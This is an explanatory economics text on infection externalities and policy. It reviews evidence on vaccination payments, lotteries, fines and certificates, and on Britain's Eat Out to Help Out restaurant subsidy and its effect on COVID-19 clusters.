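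Discounting also makes the first infections more harmful. If 10 people in a population of one million are infectious, and infections multiply by 2.4 every two weeks, an eleventh case brings the whole epidemic forward by about a day and a half. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, this raises the total cost of the epidemic by 0.02 percent, which is equivalent to about 125 extra infections if 600,000 people will eventually catch the disease. Schnyder and colleagues' model has no discounting, which is one reason its planner puts such a low value on preventing the first cases.

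Even when an extra infection benefits other people on average, some gain more than others. In *Externality and COVID‐19*, Leeson and Rouanet give the example of elderly people who isolate completely because an infection could kill them. It makes little difference to them whether 10 or 30 percent of other people are infectious, but every extra month of isolation is a burden. They may therefore prefer a short epidemic with a high peak, while the harm falls on the people whose infections shorten it.

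### What weakens the immunity argument

The argument assumes that the epidemic can end only through infection. If a vaccine may arrive first, someone who avoids infection today may never be infected. Garibaldi and colleagues assumed that a perfect vaccine had a 5 percent chance of arriving in each two-week period, which means an average wait of 40 weeks. This possibility hardly changed people's behaviour, but the planner now chose much more distancing than they did. Under the planner's policy, about 80 percent of people would still be susceptible after nearly four years without a vaccine, though the chance of waiting that long is about half a percent.

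Full hospitals also weaken the argument, because a quick epidemic has a high peak. In another simulation, Garibaldi and colleagues made the cost of an infection rise with the number of people infected at once, so that it was 82 percent higher when 10 percent of the population was infected. This offset the race to shield almost exactly, and people's behaviour came very close to the optimum. Garibaldi and colleagues call the close match a coincidence of the numbers they chose.

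The most serious problem is that immunity may not last. If R0 is 2.5 and immunity lasts ten months on average, people living normally would eventually catch the disease about every 17 months on average. The epidemic then doesn't end after a fixed number of infections, and someone who catches the disease protects others only until her immunity fades.

Çenesiz and Guimarães (2020), in *COVID-19*, compared the equilibrium with the social optimum when immunity fades. In their basic model, the disease becomes endemic, and both the planner and self-interested people keep distancing until a vaccine or cure arrives. The effect of fading immunity on the gap between equilibrium and optimum depends on how likely a vaccine is. A lower chance of a vaccine makes the planner less willing to postpone infections if immunity is permanent, because most of them will happen anyway. If immunity fades, it makes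 the planner want more distancing from the start, because the endemic disease will cause losses for longer. Self-interested people behave almost the same in both cases for more than six months, until infections are near their peak. Fading immunity therefore makes it more likely that people are too careless.

With a vaccine expected in 18 months and a fatality rate of 0.64 percent, the planner's policy was nearly the same for over a year whether or not immunity lasted. Distancing was already so strict that more of it would have been very costly. But at a fatality rate of about 0.2 percent, the planner restricted activity more in the early months if immunity faded.

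Çenesiz and Guimarães also considered people who lose their immunity but keep some protection. If they are harder to infect a second time, or pass on less virus, the disease may not become endemic. If instead a second infection is only milder, they have less reason to be careful but can still infect others, so they may go out too much.

Later models of COVID-19 assume that immunity fades. In *A COVID-19 model incorporating variants, vaccination, waning immunity, and population behavior* (2022), protection from both vaccination and infection declines, and people need regular vaccination to maintain it. In *Prediction of the next major outbreak of COVID-19 in Mainland China* (2023), the population's immunity falls even after a first wave that infects 70, 80 or 90 percent of people, then rises again with the next wave. These results are projections, but the Omicron variant did infect many people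 who had recovered from earlier variants. A variant that escapes existing immunity has the same effect as fading immunity, but it can affect the whole population within weeks.

The case for subsidising activity to build immunity was therefore weak for COVID-19. It would be stronger for a disease that gives lifelong immunity, has no vaccine expected and never fills the hospitals.

### Fewer partners, riskier partners

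Caution can also harm others when a disease gives no immunity. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, modeled people who differ in how many sexual partners they have. When HIV becomes more common, people with few partners have a strong reason to cut back. If people with many partners cut back by a smaller proportion, they make up more of the pool of available partners, and the average partner becomes riskier.

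Suppose 900 people each have 2 partners a year and 100 people each have 18. Partners meet at random and cannot tell how many partners someone has had. HIV prevalence is 1 percent in the first group and 9 percent in the second. Now the less active group halves its number of partners, while people in the more active group still have 18 each and find replacements within the pool.

| | Before | After |
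|---|---|---|
| Less active group's share of the pool | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a random partner has HIV | 5% | 6.3% |
| Infected partners a year, less active person | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Infected partners a year, more active person | 0.90 | 1.14 |

The less active people have protected themselves, but they have made the pool more dangerous for everyone else. The change can even determine whether the disease persists. People with many partners are more likely to become infected. Before the change, half of the pool has 2 partners a year and half has 18, so a newly infected person has 10 on average. After the change, the average is 12.3. If HIV passes to 1 percent of partners and an infected person stays sexually active for nine years, each early case leads to 0.9 others before the change and 1.11 after it. The epidemic now grows instead of dying out because nine tenths of the population became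 more cautious.

In this model, a person who has fewer partners than before increases the spread if they have less than half as many as the average newly infected person. That cutoff is 5 partners a year, and everyone in the less active group is below it. *Can Having Fewer Partners Increase Prevalence of Aids?* applied standard epidemic models to surveys of sexual activity and concluded, from preliminary calculations, that most people had so few partners that having even fewer would raise long-run prevalence. *The effect of changing sexual activity on HIV prevalence* (Kremer and Morcom, 1998) reported that this was true of many people in populations where HIV was rare.

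Kremer argues that fatalism may keep very active people from cutting back. If each partner carries a 1 percent chance of infection, someone with 18 partners who adds another raises her total risk by 0.83 percentage points. If the chance is 20 percent, another partner adds only 0.36 points, because she will almost certainly catch the disease anyway. For someone with one partner, the rise from 1 to 20 percent makes adding a second 16 times as dangerous. A more dangerous pool of partners can therefore drive out cautious people, and the pool becomes more dangerous still because the least cautious remain. Kremer showed that the same population can end up with either high or low prevalence, so early public health efforts may have lasting effects.

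The partner-pool effect does not mean that governments should subsidise casual sex, because they can subsidise condoms, which make a less active person's encounters safer without removing her from the pool. The effect is weaker if very active people cannot easily replace the partners who withdraw, and it disappears if everyone cuts back by the same proportion. It is less relevant to respiratory infections, because when cautious people avoid a bar, the remaining customers usually meet fewer people.

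Small trials can miss this effect because a few hundred participants barely change the pool. *An Equilibrium Model of the African HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (Greenwood, Kircher and colleagues, 2013) modelled Malawi, where 11 percent of the population had HIV and 18 percent of sexual encounters were casual. It concluded that a policy's effectiveness depends on how people change their behaviour, including population-wide effects that field experiments typically leave out.

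### Do people and businesses already limit the harm?

Leeson and Rouanet argue for a smaller correction on different grounds. They accept that COVID-19 infections usually harm others, but think economists exaggerate how much of this harm remains uncorrected without government.

Leeson and Rouanet compare an epidemic with a factory that pollutes a pond. A filter would cost the factory's owner money and bring him no benefit, so he pollutes as much as suits him, however dirty the pond becomes. A person who keeps her distance from others, by contrast, also protects herself, so she becomes more careful as the disease spreads. Leeson and Rouanet cite a study that attributed three quarters of the fall in social activity in Japan to changes in the number of infections, and only a quarter to government measures. Another study they cite found that distancing did not change after the Wisconsin Supreme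 Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order.

Businesses have a reason to limit infection too. A shop that feels dangerous loses customers, and an employer with a dangerous workplace has to pay higher wages. In the spring of 2020, the grocery chain Whole Foods paid its hourly workers an extra $2 an hour for the risk. Shops required masks, limited how many people could enter and reserved hours for elderly customers. If customers and workers know the risk and still come, the prices, service or wages must make it worthwhile for them. Leeson and Rouanet conclude that infections between people at the same site are then not an externality.

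They also argue that the harm one person does to another cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest way to avoid it. If a protective suit would keep someone safe, the harm to her is at most the cost of wearing it, even if an infection would kill her. They therefore consider Bethune and Korinek's social cost of $286,000 per infection far too high.

The main weakness, which Leeson and Rouanet partly concede, is onward transmission. A shopper who accepts a risk of illness in return for low prices isn't considering the people she might later infect. The shop's owner has no reason to consider the infections she causes elsewhere. Leeson and Rouanet call these infections cross-site externalities and regard them as the best argument for government intervention. They suggest that businesses can reduce them by testing customers or checking their temperatures, but temperature checks miss infected people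 who have no fever.

Self-protection also gives people little reason to be careful when they have little to fear from infection. Leeson and Rouanet acknowledge that this applies to selfish people who are already infected. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, adds the example of healthy children, who are unlikely to become seriously ill but may infect elderly relatives. When infections are hidden, businesses have more trouble turning infected people away, but those people may also stay careful, as in Jarosch and colleagues' model.

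The limit on harm applies to each exposure, so the total harm from an infection can still be large. Suppose an infectious person exposes 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the disease and would lose $80,000 from it. The expected loss is $80 each, or $80,000 in total. If a $10 mask removed the risk, the total harm would be at most $10,000. But people who can protect themselves that cheaply already have a reason to do so. The risks that remain are mostly those that would cost more than $80 to avoid, and for these the harm is still the full $80 per person.

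The argument about businesses is more useful for setting a tax. The infections that a business has a reason to prevent are roughly the static externality, and those that its visitors pass on later are roughly the dynamic one. If a restaurant already limits crowding as much as its customers would want, a tax on meals needs to cover only the harm from infections that diners pass on after they leave. A tax on rides on a crowded city bus, where passengers have no safer service to choose, would have to cover both externalities.

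## Paying people to be vaccinated: trials, lotteries and fines

A vaccination leaves a record, so a government can pay for it directly, which it cannot do for most kinds of distancing. By the summer of 2021, COVID-19 vaccines were free and plentiful in many rich countries, yet millions of adults had not taken one. The remaining obstacles were time, side effects and fear, and a government could offset them only by paying people who got vaccinated or penalising those who didn't. Payments ranged from about $4 in Vancouver to €150 in Greece, and twenty American states held lotteries. Most of these schemes covered everybody in a place at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, so the best evidence comes from trials in which researchers chose at random who got the offer.

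### A 200-kronor payment in Sweden

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49. Each person received an online survey as soon as the first Swedish regions opened vaccination to their age group. The survey offered 1,131 of them 200 kronor, about $24, for having a first dose within 30 days. A control group of 2,778 received no offer, and the remaining participants received reminders or other encouragement without money. The results are based on Sweden's national vaccination register rather than on participants' own reports.

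In the control group, 71.6 percent got vaccinated within 30 days. The payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points (P = 0.005), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. Rich and poor people responded about equally. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) reports that uptake was still higher three months later, so the payment did more than hurry people who would soon have been vaccinated anyway.

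### What one more vaccination cost

Everyone who met the deadline received the 200 kronor, including those who needed no persuasion. For every 100 people who got the offer, the payments were:

| | People | Total paid, kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Would have come anyway | 71.6 | 14,320 |
| Came because of the payment | 4.2 | 840 |
| Did not come | 24.2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 15,160 |

The payments cost about 3,600 kronor, or $430, for each additional person vaccinated (15,160 divided by 4.2). That is eighteen times the individual payment, because 94 percent of the money went to people who would have been vaccinated without it. The figure is uncertain, ranging from about 2,200 to 11,000 kronor across the confidence interval.

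This is what the scheme costs the government, but it costs society much less, because the payments only move money from taxpayers to vaccinated people. The 4.2 extra people were vaccinated for 200 kronor but would not have been without payment, so the trip and the worry presumably cost each of them between zero and 200 kronor, or perhaps 100 on average. If the cost of public funds is 20 percent, raising the money adds about 720 kronor per additional person. The total is then about 820 kronor, or $100, plus the dose and the nurse's time.

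Payments to people who would have been vaccinated anyway therefore matter only because of the cost of public funds and who receives the money. In Sweden, people with degrees and higher incomes were more likely to get vaccinated, so more of the money went to them.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues also point out that the payments are transfers, and they think the scheme was probably worth its cost, though they did not do a full analysis. A rough check supports them. Brehm, Brehm and Saavedra (2021), in *The Ohio Vaccine Lottery and Starting Vaccination Rates*, estimate that 75,000 extra vaccinations in Ohio would save at least six lives, and they value a life at $9.8 million. Each vaccination is then worth at least $780, which is more than the whole $430. But Ohio's figure covers all ages, while the Swedes in the trial were under 50 and faced a much lower risk of death. In the other direction,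 the comparison leaves out most of the benefit of infecting fewer people.

### Paying people who have already waited

A government could avoid most unnecessary payments by letting the willing get vaccinated first and then offering money to the rest. Chang, Jacobson and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*, tested this in Contra Costa County, California, where all adults had been eligible since the end of March 2021. Between May and July, they recruited 2,701 unvaccinated members of a public health plan for people on low incomes (J-PAL, *Providing Financial Incentives and Behavioral Nudges to Encourage Covid-19 Vaccine Uptake*). At the end of a survey, they offered some of them $10 or $50 to get vaccinated within two weeks.

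Only 8.8 percent of the control group had a first dose within 30 days, and payments of $10 or $50 did not raise this rate. The confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 1 percentage point for the two payment groups combined, and $50 worked no better than $10. Half of the participants had household incomes below about $30,000, so $50 was not trivial to them.

The contrast with Sweden is larger than it looks. Without the payment, 28.4 percent of the Swedish participants would have stayed away. The payment persuaded about 15 percent of that group, which raised vaccination by 4.2 points. The same success rate in California would have raised it by more than 13 points. The most likely explanation is that the two trials reached different people. Most Swedes who had not been vaccinated within a month of becoming eligible were probably busy or undecided, while the Californians had already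 passed up a free vaccine for weeks.

A later trial in the same county involved 57,893 patients who had completed their first course but had not booked a booster. According to J-PAL, a reminder raised booster uptake by 0.86 percentage points from a base of 2.65 percent, and a reminder with an offer of $25 raised it by 0.82 points, no more than the reminder alone.

*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of payments that covered almost the entire adult population of Ravensburg, Germany. In November 2021, the city wrote to 41,548 adults about seven public vaccination events. At half of the addresses, the letter to one resident offered €20 for getting vaccinated at an event, and another €20 if more than 900 residents did so. Of the 5,016 people with this offer, 87 came, compared with 99 of the 5,016 people in the comparison group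 at the other addresses. The estimated effect is −0.25 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.28.

This is weaker evidence against payments than it seems. The trial recorded only vaccinations at the city's own events. Payments can do little to raise total uptake when doses are scarce, and the first event had long queues and too few doses, so staff turned latecomers away.

In *Payments and freedoms*, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022) asked 782 unvaccinated Germans in April 2021 whether they would accept a vaccine for sums of up to €10,000. The share who agreed rose significantly only at €3,250 or more. The question was hypothetical, and people may name a higher price on principle than they would insist on in practice. Still, the result suggests that a few dozen euros mostly persuade people who are already close to getting vaccinated, rather than those who have firmly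 decided against it.

Payments can also raise vaccination late in a campaign or in poor places when the obstacle is practical. *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* describes a trial in rural Ghana in which cash raised reported vaccination after eight weeks from 36.3 to 40 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 0.3 to 6.9 points). A health message raised it by almost as much, and the trial could not distinguish the two effects. Detroit paid residents who brought neighbours to be vaccinated, which helped with transport as well as motivation. *Vaccination Diffusion and Incentive* estimates that the scheme raised the weekly rate of first doses from 0.86 to 1.25 percent of the population, though without a randomised comparison.

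*Policy makers believe money motivates more than it does* summarises a meta-analysis and a systematic review that both found financial incentives raise vaccination slightly on average, with no effect in a relatively large share of studies. Policy makers expected payments to work better than this evidence justifies. *The Influence of Financial Incentives on Vaccination Hesitancy*, a 2025 review of nineteen studies, found mixed results, with older people more likely to respond.

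### Lentils, plates and phone credit

The most successful trial took place well before COVID-19, in villages around Udaipur in Rajasthan, India. Few children there had all their basic vaccinations, partly because the nurse was often absent from the local clinic. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2010) set up a reliable monthly vaccination camp in 60 villages, chosen at random from 134. In half of the 60, parents also received a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates when the child completed the course.

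| | Fully immunised children | Cost per fully immunised child |
|---|---|---|
| No camp | 6% | – |
| Reliable camp | 18% | $56 |
| Reliable camp with lentils and plates | 39% | $28 |

*The incremental cost of improving immunization coverage in India* cites these figures as rare evidence on what such schemes cost. Giving food away halved the cost per child because it brought in more families, and the nurse and the camp cost almost the same whether ten families came or twenty. In Sweden, by contrast, most people got vaccinated without being paid, and the payments were the main expense.

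A kilogram of lentils gave parents with no strong objection a reason to come this month instead of next, but it would not change the mind of a parent who thought vaccines were dangerous. Judging by the camps without food, just under half of the families who completed the course would have done so without the lentils, whereas in Sweden 94 percent of the people paid would have been vaccinated anyway.

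A large follow-up trial in Haryana, another Indian state, used mobile phone credit in place of lentils. *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 combinations of payments, text reminders and local "ambassadors" who spread the word about vaccination days. The most effective combination used all three, with payments that rose at each visit, and increased the number of vaccinations by 44 percent. The cheapest combination per vaccination used no payments, only reminders and ambassadors whom other villagers had named as good at passing on news. It produced about 9 percent more vaccinations per dollar than the existing programme.

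Payments also fail if people receive them whether or not they vaccinate. In Zimbabwe, cash transfers did not significantly raise the number of children with complete vaccinations, even when the money was supposed to depend on vaccination. *Realist Synthesis of the International Theory and Evidence* notes that officials did not always enforce the condition, and that mobile teams already brought the vaccines to families. Convenient access can also take the place of payment. In a trial in England, shopping vouchers raised uptake of the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, but *Financial Incentives for Increasing Uptake of HPV Vaccinations* reports that school programmes had reached more girls without vouchers.

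### Ohio's million-dollar lottery

Unlike the total cost of paying each person a fixed amount, a lottery's prize fund does not grow as more people get vaccinated. On 12 May 2021, the governor of Ohio announced Vax-a-Million, which would give $1 million to one vaccinated adult in each of five weekly draws, and university scholarships to five teenagers. The scheme cost $5.6 million in total.

The chance of winning the first prize was about 1 in 2.7 million, so a ticket was worth about 37 cents on average, and all five draws together were worth less than $2. A lottery worth so little per person can work only if people overestimate their chances or if the publicity gets them to act. One winner told a newspaper that he had kept hesitating about the vaccine and went to get it as soon as the lottery started.

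The state soon reported a 28 percent rise in vaccinations, and the governor spoke of 45 percent. Other states copied the idea within weeks. But both figures only compared Ohio's vaccinations with those of a week or two earlier. On 10 May, two days before the announcement, American regulators had authorised the Pfizer vaccine for children aged 12 to 15. On 13 May, federal health officials said that vaccinated people could stop wearing masks in most places. Vaccinations would probably have risen anyway, as they did in neighbouring Indiana.

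Brehm and colleagues compared Ohio's counties with similar ones in Indiana, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which had no lottery at the time. They estimate that the lottery led to 50,000 to 100,000 additional first doses, mostly in the two weeks before the first draw, at a cost of about $75 each, roughly a sixth of the Swedish cost.

A study by Walkey and colleagues in JAMA found no effect of Ohio's lottery on vaccinations. The researchers compared first doses among adults in Ohio with those in states without a lottery, according to *Million-dollar Ohio COVID lottery didn't drive vaccine uptake*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. After the lottery was announced, the decline in vaccinations slowed in both places, slightly more so outside Ohio. Walkey and colleagues suggest that the decline slowed because parents got vaccinated when they took their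 newly eligible children.

### Why the evaluations disagreed

Estimates of the Ohio lottery's effect depend heavily on which places are used to judge what would have happened without it. Before the announcement, vaccinations were falling faster in the rest of the country than in Ohio. Brehm and colleagues argue that the rest of the country is therefore a poor comparison, and they chose counties whose earlier trends matched Ohio's.

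Other studies compared Ohio with a "synthetic Ohio", a weighted average of states whose past vaccination rates together tracked Ohio's. The weights are sensitive to debatable choices, such as the starting date and whether to include income or voting patterns. Of 72 versions of this calculation for first doses, 59 gave a negative effect. Yet two teams that used the method found 82,000 and 115,000 extra first doses.

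The studies also differed in the outcomes they measured, the periods they covered and the data they used. A first dose was enough to enter the draw, so somebody who got vaccinated in response would not be fully vaccinated for at least three weeks, and some never returned for a second dose. Studies that measured full vaccination on the day of the last draw could easily miss an effect that studies of first doses picked up. A short study period can instead overstate the lasting effect. If people got vaccinated in May instead of July, a study that ends in June counts a gain that later disappears. Brehm and colleagues used state records of when each dose was given, because the federal figures appeared to lag behind and blurred the change in vaccinations at the announcement.

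These choices matter because any effect was small. 50,000 to 100,000 people is 0.4 to 0.9 percent of Ohio's population, and corrections to some states' vaccination records were about as large. The disagreement is over whether there was a small effect or none. Either way, there was no surge of the kind the governor described.

Studies covering several states reached different conclusions. Dave, Friedson and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Statewide COVID-19 Lottery Announcements and Vaccinations*, compared 19 states that held lotteries with the others and found no increase in vaccinations. *Implementation of State Vaccine Incentive Lottery Programs and Uptake of COVID-19 Vaccinations* found an increase overall and in Ohio, Maryland, Oregon and Washington, but none in Arkansas, Kentucky or West Virginia.

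Fuller, Kazemian and colleagues (2022) examined 18 states separately in *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries*. First doses rose in most of them, but full vaccination did not rise in ten. They attribute this to lotteries that rewarded only the first dose. Massachusetts does not fit this explanation well, because its lottery was for fully vaccinated residents and *Did Massachusetts COVID-19 vaccine lottery increase vaccine uptake?* still found no clear effect.

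### A lottery with a randomised part

Philadelphia's lottery in the summer of 2021 was partly an experiment. Milkman, Gandhi and Duckworth (2022), in *What we learned from Philadelphia's vaccine lottery*, describe how their team designed and paid for it. The draw automatically included every adult in the city, but winners could collect only if they had been vaccinated before their name was drawn. The designers hoped people would get vaccinated to avoid the regret of winning a prize they couldn't collect.

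The lottery had three draws and offered 36 prizes of up to $50,000. Before each draw, the team randomly picked one of the 20 postal areas with the lowest vaccination rates and reserved half of that draw's prizes for its residents. This made them 50 to 100 times as likely to win as other Philadelphians. A place in the draw was worth about $3 to $5 for them and about 5 cents for everyone else in the city.

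The better odds did not raise vaccination in the chosen areas. Milkman and colleagues are confident that this part of the scheme produced less than one extra vaccination for every $4,690 of prizes. Residents had noticed the better odds and wanted to win, since they were especially eager to confirm their contact details.

Their estimate for the lottery as a whole is much more favourable, at one extra vaccination for every $16 of prizes. But it comes from a comparison with other Pennsylvania counties, and Pittsburgh had a similar rise without a lottery. The randomised result is more reliable, and it suggests that bigger prizes would not have helped Ohio much. It cannot exclude an effect of the publicity, because that reached the whole city.

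### Fines and certificates

A fine gives people the same financial reason to get vaccinated as a payment of the same size. If Sweden had fined people 200 kronor for missing the deadline and they had responded the same way, the government would have collected 4,840 kronor per 100 people instead of paying out 15,160. The unvaccinated, who were poorer on average, would have paid the fines.

Greece gave young adults €150 for a first dose in 2021, and in January 2022 it began to fine people over 60 who had not had one. The fine was €50 for January and €100 for each month after that, and the tax office collected it. About half a million people over 60 were unvaccinated when the government announced the fine at the end of November. Many of them then got vaccinated, but it is hard to say how many did so because of the fine, since Greece had barred unvaccinated people from restaurants, cinemas and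 gyms a week before the announcement, and news of the Omicron variant broke at about the same time. The government suspended the fine in April 2022.

On 11 January 2022, Quebec's premier announced a "health contribution" that adults would have to pay if they refused the vaccine without a medical reason. The health minister reported 7,000 bookings for first doses that day, up from 5,000 the day before. But bookings had already jumped after the province announced, only days earlier, that liquor and cannabis shops would require proof of vaccination. The premier dropped the tax on 1 February, before setting an amount, saying it was dividing the population.

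Vaccination certificates, which people had to show at restaurants and other venues, had larger measured effects than most payments. In *COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake*, Karaivanov and colleagues (2022) compared Canadian provinces that introduced certificates at different times and found that weekly first doses rose by more than 60 percent after an announcement. For France, Italy and Germany, they compared uptake with a projection of earlier trends and estimated that certificates had raised the share of people with a first dose by 8, 12 and 5 percentage points by the end of October 2021.

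The European estimates are less secure than the Canadian ones because they assume that vaccinations would otherwise have followed their earlier trend. By contrast, in the survey by Sprengholz and colleagues in April 2021, the promise of freedoms for vaccinated people did not change intentions. The restrictions were hypothetical at the time, and in one version of the question a negative test gave the same access. Losing access to cafés for months is a much heavier penalty than missing out on $24.

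Certificates are more wasteful than fines because the government can return the revenue from fines, and restaurants also lose some customers under certificates. But certificates keep some unvaccinated people from infecting other diners, which is useful if the vaccine reduces transmission and the disease is common. Whether a certificate is better than a fine therefore depends on the state of the epidemic as well as on how many people it persuades to get vaccinated.

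### Does money drive out public spirit?

Critics fear that payments could make people less willing to be vaccinated in the long run. Someone who got vaccinated to protect others may come to see it as a paid job and refuse the next dose unless paid again. Others may take the payment as a sign that the vaccine is risky. Economists call the first effect crowding out, and it would make a subsidy less useful than in the models, where the money simply adds to people's other reasons.

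Schneider and colleagues tested this by following 5,019 participants from the Swedish trial. Those who had been eligible for 200 kronor for their first dose got nothing for the second, yet they were no less likely to have it than those who had not been eligible. The difference was +0.055 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.010 to 0.120). A standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome, so the interval rules out a fall of more than half a percentage point.

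In a January 2022 survey, people who had received the offer felt as much of a duty to get vaccinated as people who had not, trusted the health authorities as much and considered the vaccines as safe. They did not feel coerced, and they gave as much of their own money to charities that promote vaccination. None of the 21 outcomes showed a statistically significant harm.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that they can reject even small negative effects, but their threshold for "small" is a generous 0.2 standard deviations. For third doses, which a second survey asked about in June 2022, the confidence interval extends down to −0.097 standard deviations. That could mean a fall of almost 5 percentage points, as large as the original gain. Serious crowding out is still unlikely, because the estimate is practically zero and the effect on second doses is measured much more precisely. But only about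 half of the participants answered the second survey, and few people in the trial were strongly opposed to vaccines.

A second experiment covered 3,062 people in 12 American states that had run incentive schemes. Most had never heard of the schemes, so the researchers told half of the participants about them and compared the two groups. Five days later, the informed group was no less willing to have another dose and trusted the state government about as much as the others. In Sweden, it made no difference whether people heard that researchers or the public health agency had been involved in the payments.

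A few results suggest that payments can reduce vaccination. In California, vaccination fell by 4 to 5 percentage points among people over 40 who were offered money, and by about 4 points among supporters of Donald Trump who were offered $50. But Chang and colleagues looked at many subgroups, and each of these results was barely statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. In Ravensburg, people who lived with someone who had the offer were 0.29 percentage points less likely to get a booster at the advertised events. The gap disappeared when Ternovski and colleagues counted later events that the letters had not mentioned, and they suggest that these people waited because they expected queues. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, which reviews studies of payments, mandates and certificates, finds little evidence overall that payments undermine vaccination.

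Crowding out can matter only if many people already get vaccinated for the sake of others. Shim and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of altruism on influenza vaccination decisions*, used a survey to estimate how much weight people put on protecting others. That weight was enough to move vaccination in their model from the self-interested equilibrium towards the optimum. But survey answers are a weak guide to behaviour. In California, videos about safety and health risks raised people's stated chance of getting vaccinated by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not raise vaccination.

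The Swedish trial tested an appeal to altruism by having one group list four people who would benefit if they got vaccinated. Their intention to get vaccinated rose by 2.2 percentage points and actual vaccination by 1.4, but neither change was statistically significant. Swedes may still have cared about others, since those who cared most may already have been among the 72 percent who got vaccinated without any encouragement. For people who were still undecided, a payment of 200 kronor was more effective than the appeal.

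## Subsidised restaurants, sick pay and isolation payments

Hardly any government taxed contact during COVID-19, but two subsidised it on a large scale. In the summer of 2020, Britain paid half the bill for restaurant meals and Japan paid half the cost of holidays, both to protect jobs. Other policies made staying at home cheaper by replacing the wages of people who were ill or had been near someone infectious.

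### Half-price meals in Britain

Eat Out to Help Out ran from 3 to 31 August 2020. On Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays, the government paid 50 percent of the price of food and soft drinks eaten in participating restaurants, up to £10 a person, and people could use the discount as often as they liked. Fetzer (2021), in *Subsidising the spread of COVID-19*, reports that the government spent £849 million subsidising 160 million meals, or about £5.30 a meal. According to Treasury evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), officials feared mass unemployment if people did not start spending again after the first lockdown, even where the rules allowed them to.

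People responded strongly to the discount. On discount days, restaurants on the booking service OpenTable had between 10 and 200 percent more diners than a year earlier. Some of these diners had moved their meal from the weekend, and bookings fell once the discount ended.

To find out whether the extra meals spread the virus, Fetzer divided England into 6,791 neighbourhoods of about 8,300 people and recorded a cluster whenever one of them had more than two new cases in a week. He compared neighbourhoods in the same district and week with different take-up of the discount. Before August, clusters followed similar trends in places where take-up was later high and places where it was low. About a week after the scheme began, clusters became more common in the high take-up places than in the others. The difference peaked in the scheme's last week and then shrank.

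A neighbourhood with take-up one standard deviation higher was 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a cluster in a given week. The average chance was 9.6 percent, and dividing the increase by this average gives Fetzer's headline result that the scheme caused 8 to 17 percent of new clusters, with a central estimate of about 11 percent. He estimates that it directly caused between 7,800 and 21,800 infections in England.

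High take-up might simply identify neighbourhoods where people went out a lot anyway. Fetzer therefore also used the weather, since August 2020 was unusually wet and rain at lunch or dinner time keeps people out of restaurants. This is how the chance of a cluster changed in weeks with heavy rain, in percentage points:

| When the rain fell | Four weeks before the scheme | During the scheme | Four weeks after |
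|---|---|---|---|
| Mealtimes, Monday to Wednesday | −1.2 | −2.7 | −0.3 |
| Mealtimes, Thursday to Sunday | −2.5 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| Other hours, Monday to Wednesday | +1.4 | −0.8 | +2.0 |

Only the two largest falls, −2.7 and −2.5, are statistically significant. The first is what Fetzer expected, because rain reduced infections on the days and at the hours when the discount would have drawn people in. The second is harder for him to explain, because there was no discount then. It may mean that restaurants were already spreading the virus at weekends in July. That would support the idea that eating out is risky, but not that the subsidy increased infections. The fall during the scheme is also not significantly larger than the −1.2 for the same days and hours before it.

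The speed of the effect is also puzzling. The clusters were recorded in the same week as the rain, but COVID-19 symptoms took around five days to appear, and people then had to get tested. Someone infected at dinner on Tuesday would often not have appeared in the figures until the following week, so a drop of almost a fifth within days is hard to attribute to restaurants alone.

### How much the estimate can bear

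Clark objected in *Did Eat Out to Help Out spark a second wave?* that the headline share rested on what Fetzer had called a "back of the envelope" calculation. The objection has some force, because Fetzer compared neighbourhoods with more and less take-up, and nobody could observe what would have happened in England without the scheme. His 8 to 17 percent is the effect of one standard deviation of take-up, and the effect of the whole scheme could be larger or smaller.

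Other problems probably make the estimate too low. Official figures record cases by where patients live, but diners used the discount where the restaurant was, which blurs the comparison. Young adults used the scheme two and a half times as much as people over 55, and many of their infections would have gone unnoticed. Fetzer also cites official contact-tracing data, in which the share of infections traced to restaurants rose from 5 to nearly 20 percent during August and then fell. But this share would have risen somewhat even if restaurants were safe, because more people had been to one.

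BBC News reports that Rishi Sunak, who introduced the scheme as finance minister, has argued that it prevented "devastating" job losses and did not cause the second wave. Fetzer's numbers are consistent with the claim about the second wave. The share of neighbourhoods with a cluster rose from 7 percent just before the scheme to 31 percent at the end of it, and averaged 49 percent over the following four weeks, when there was no discount. Most of that growth must have had other causes. The claim about jobs is harder to assess. *The economic impacts of the UK's Eat Out to Help Out scheme* (Gonzalez Pampillon, Nunez Chaim and Overman, 2024) used a similar comparison between areas to measure the scheme's effect on visits and employment. An earlier version of this work found that visits rose only while the discount lasted.

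The public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic has concentrated on how the government made the decision. openDemocracy reports testimony that nobody consulted the chief medical officer, the chief scientific adviser or their expert committee before the scheme started. *Eat Out to Help Out protected workers from 'devastating' job losses* (The Irish News, 2023) adds that the health secretary learned of it from the public announcement. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, reportedly called it "eat out to help out the virus" in private. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the scheme was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice" and had "undermined public health messaging", according to BBC News. These criticisms of the process do not establish how many infections the scheme caused.

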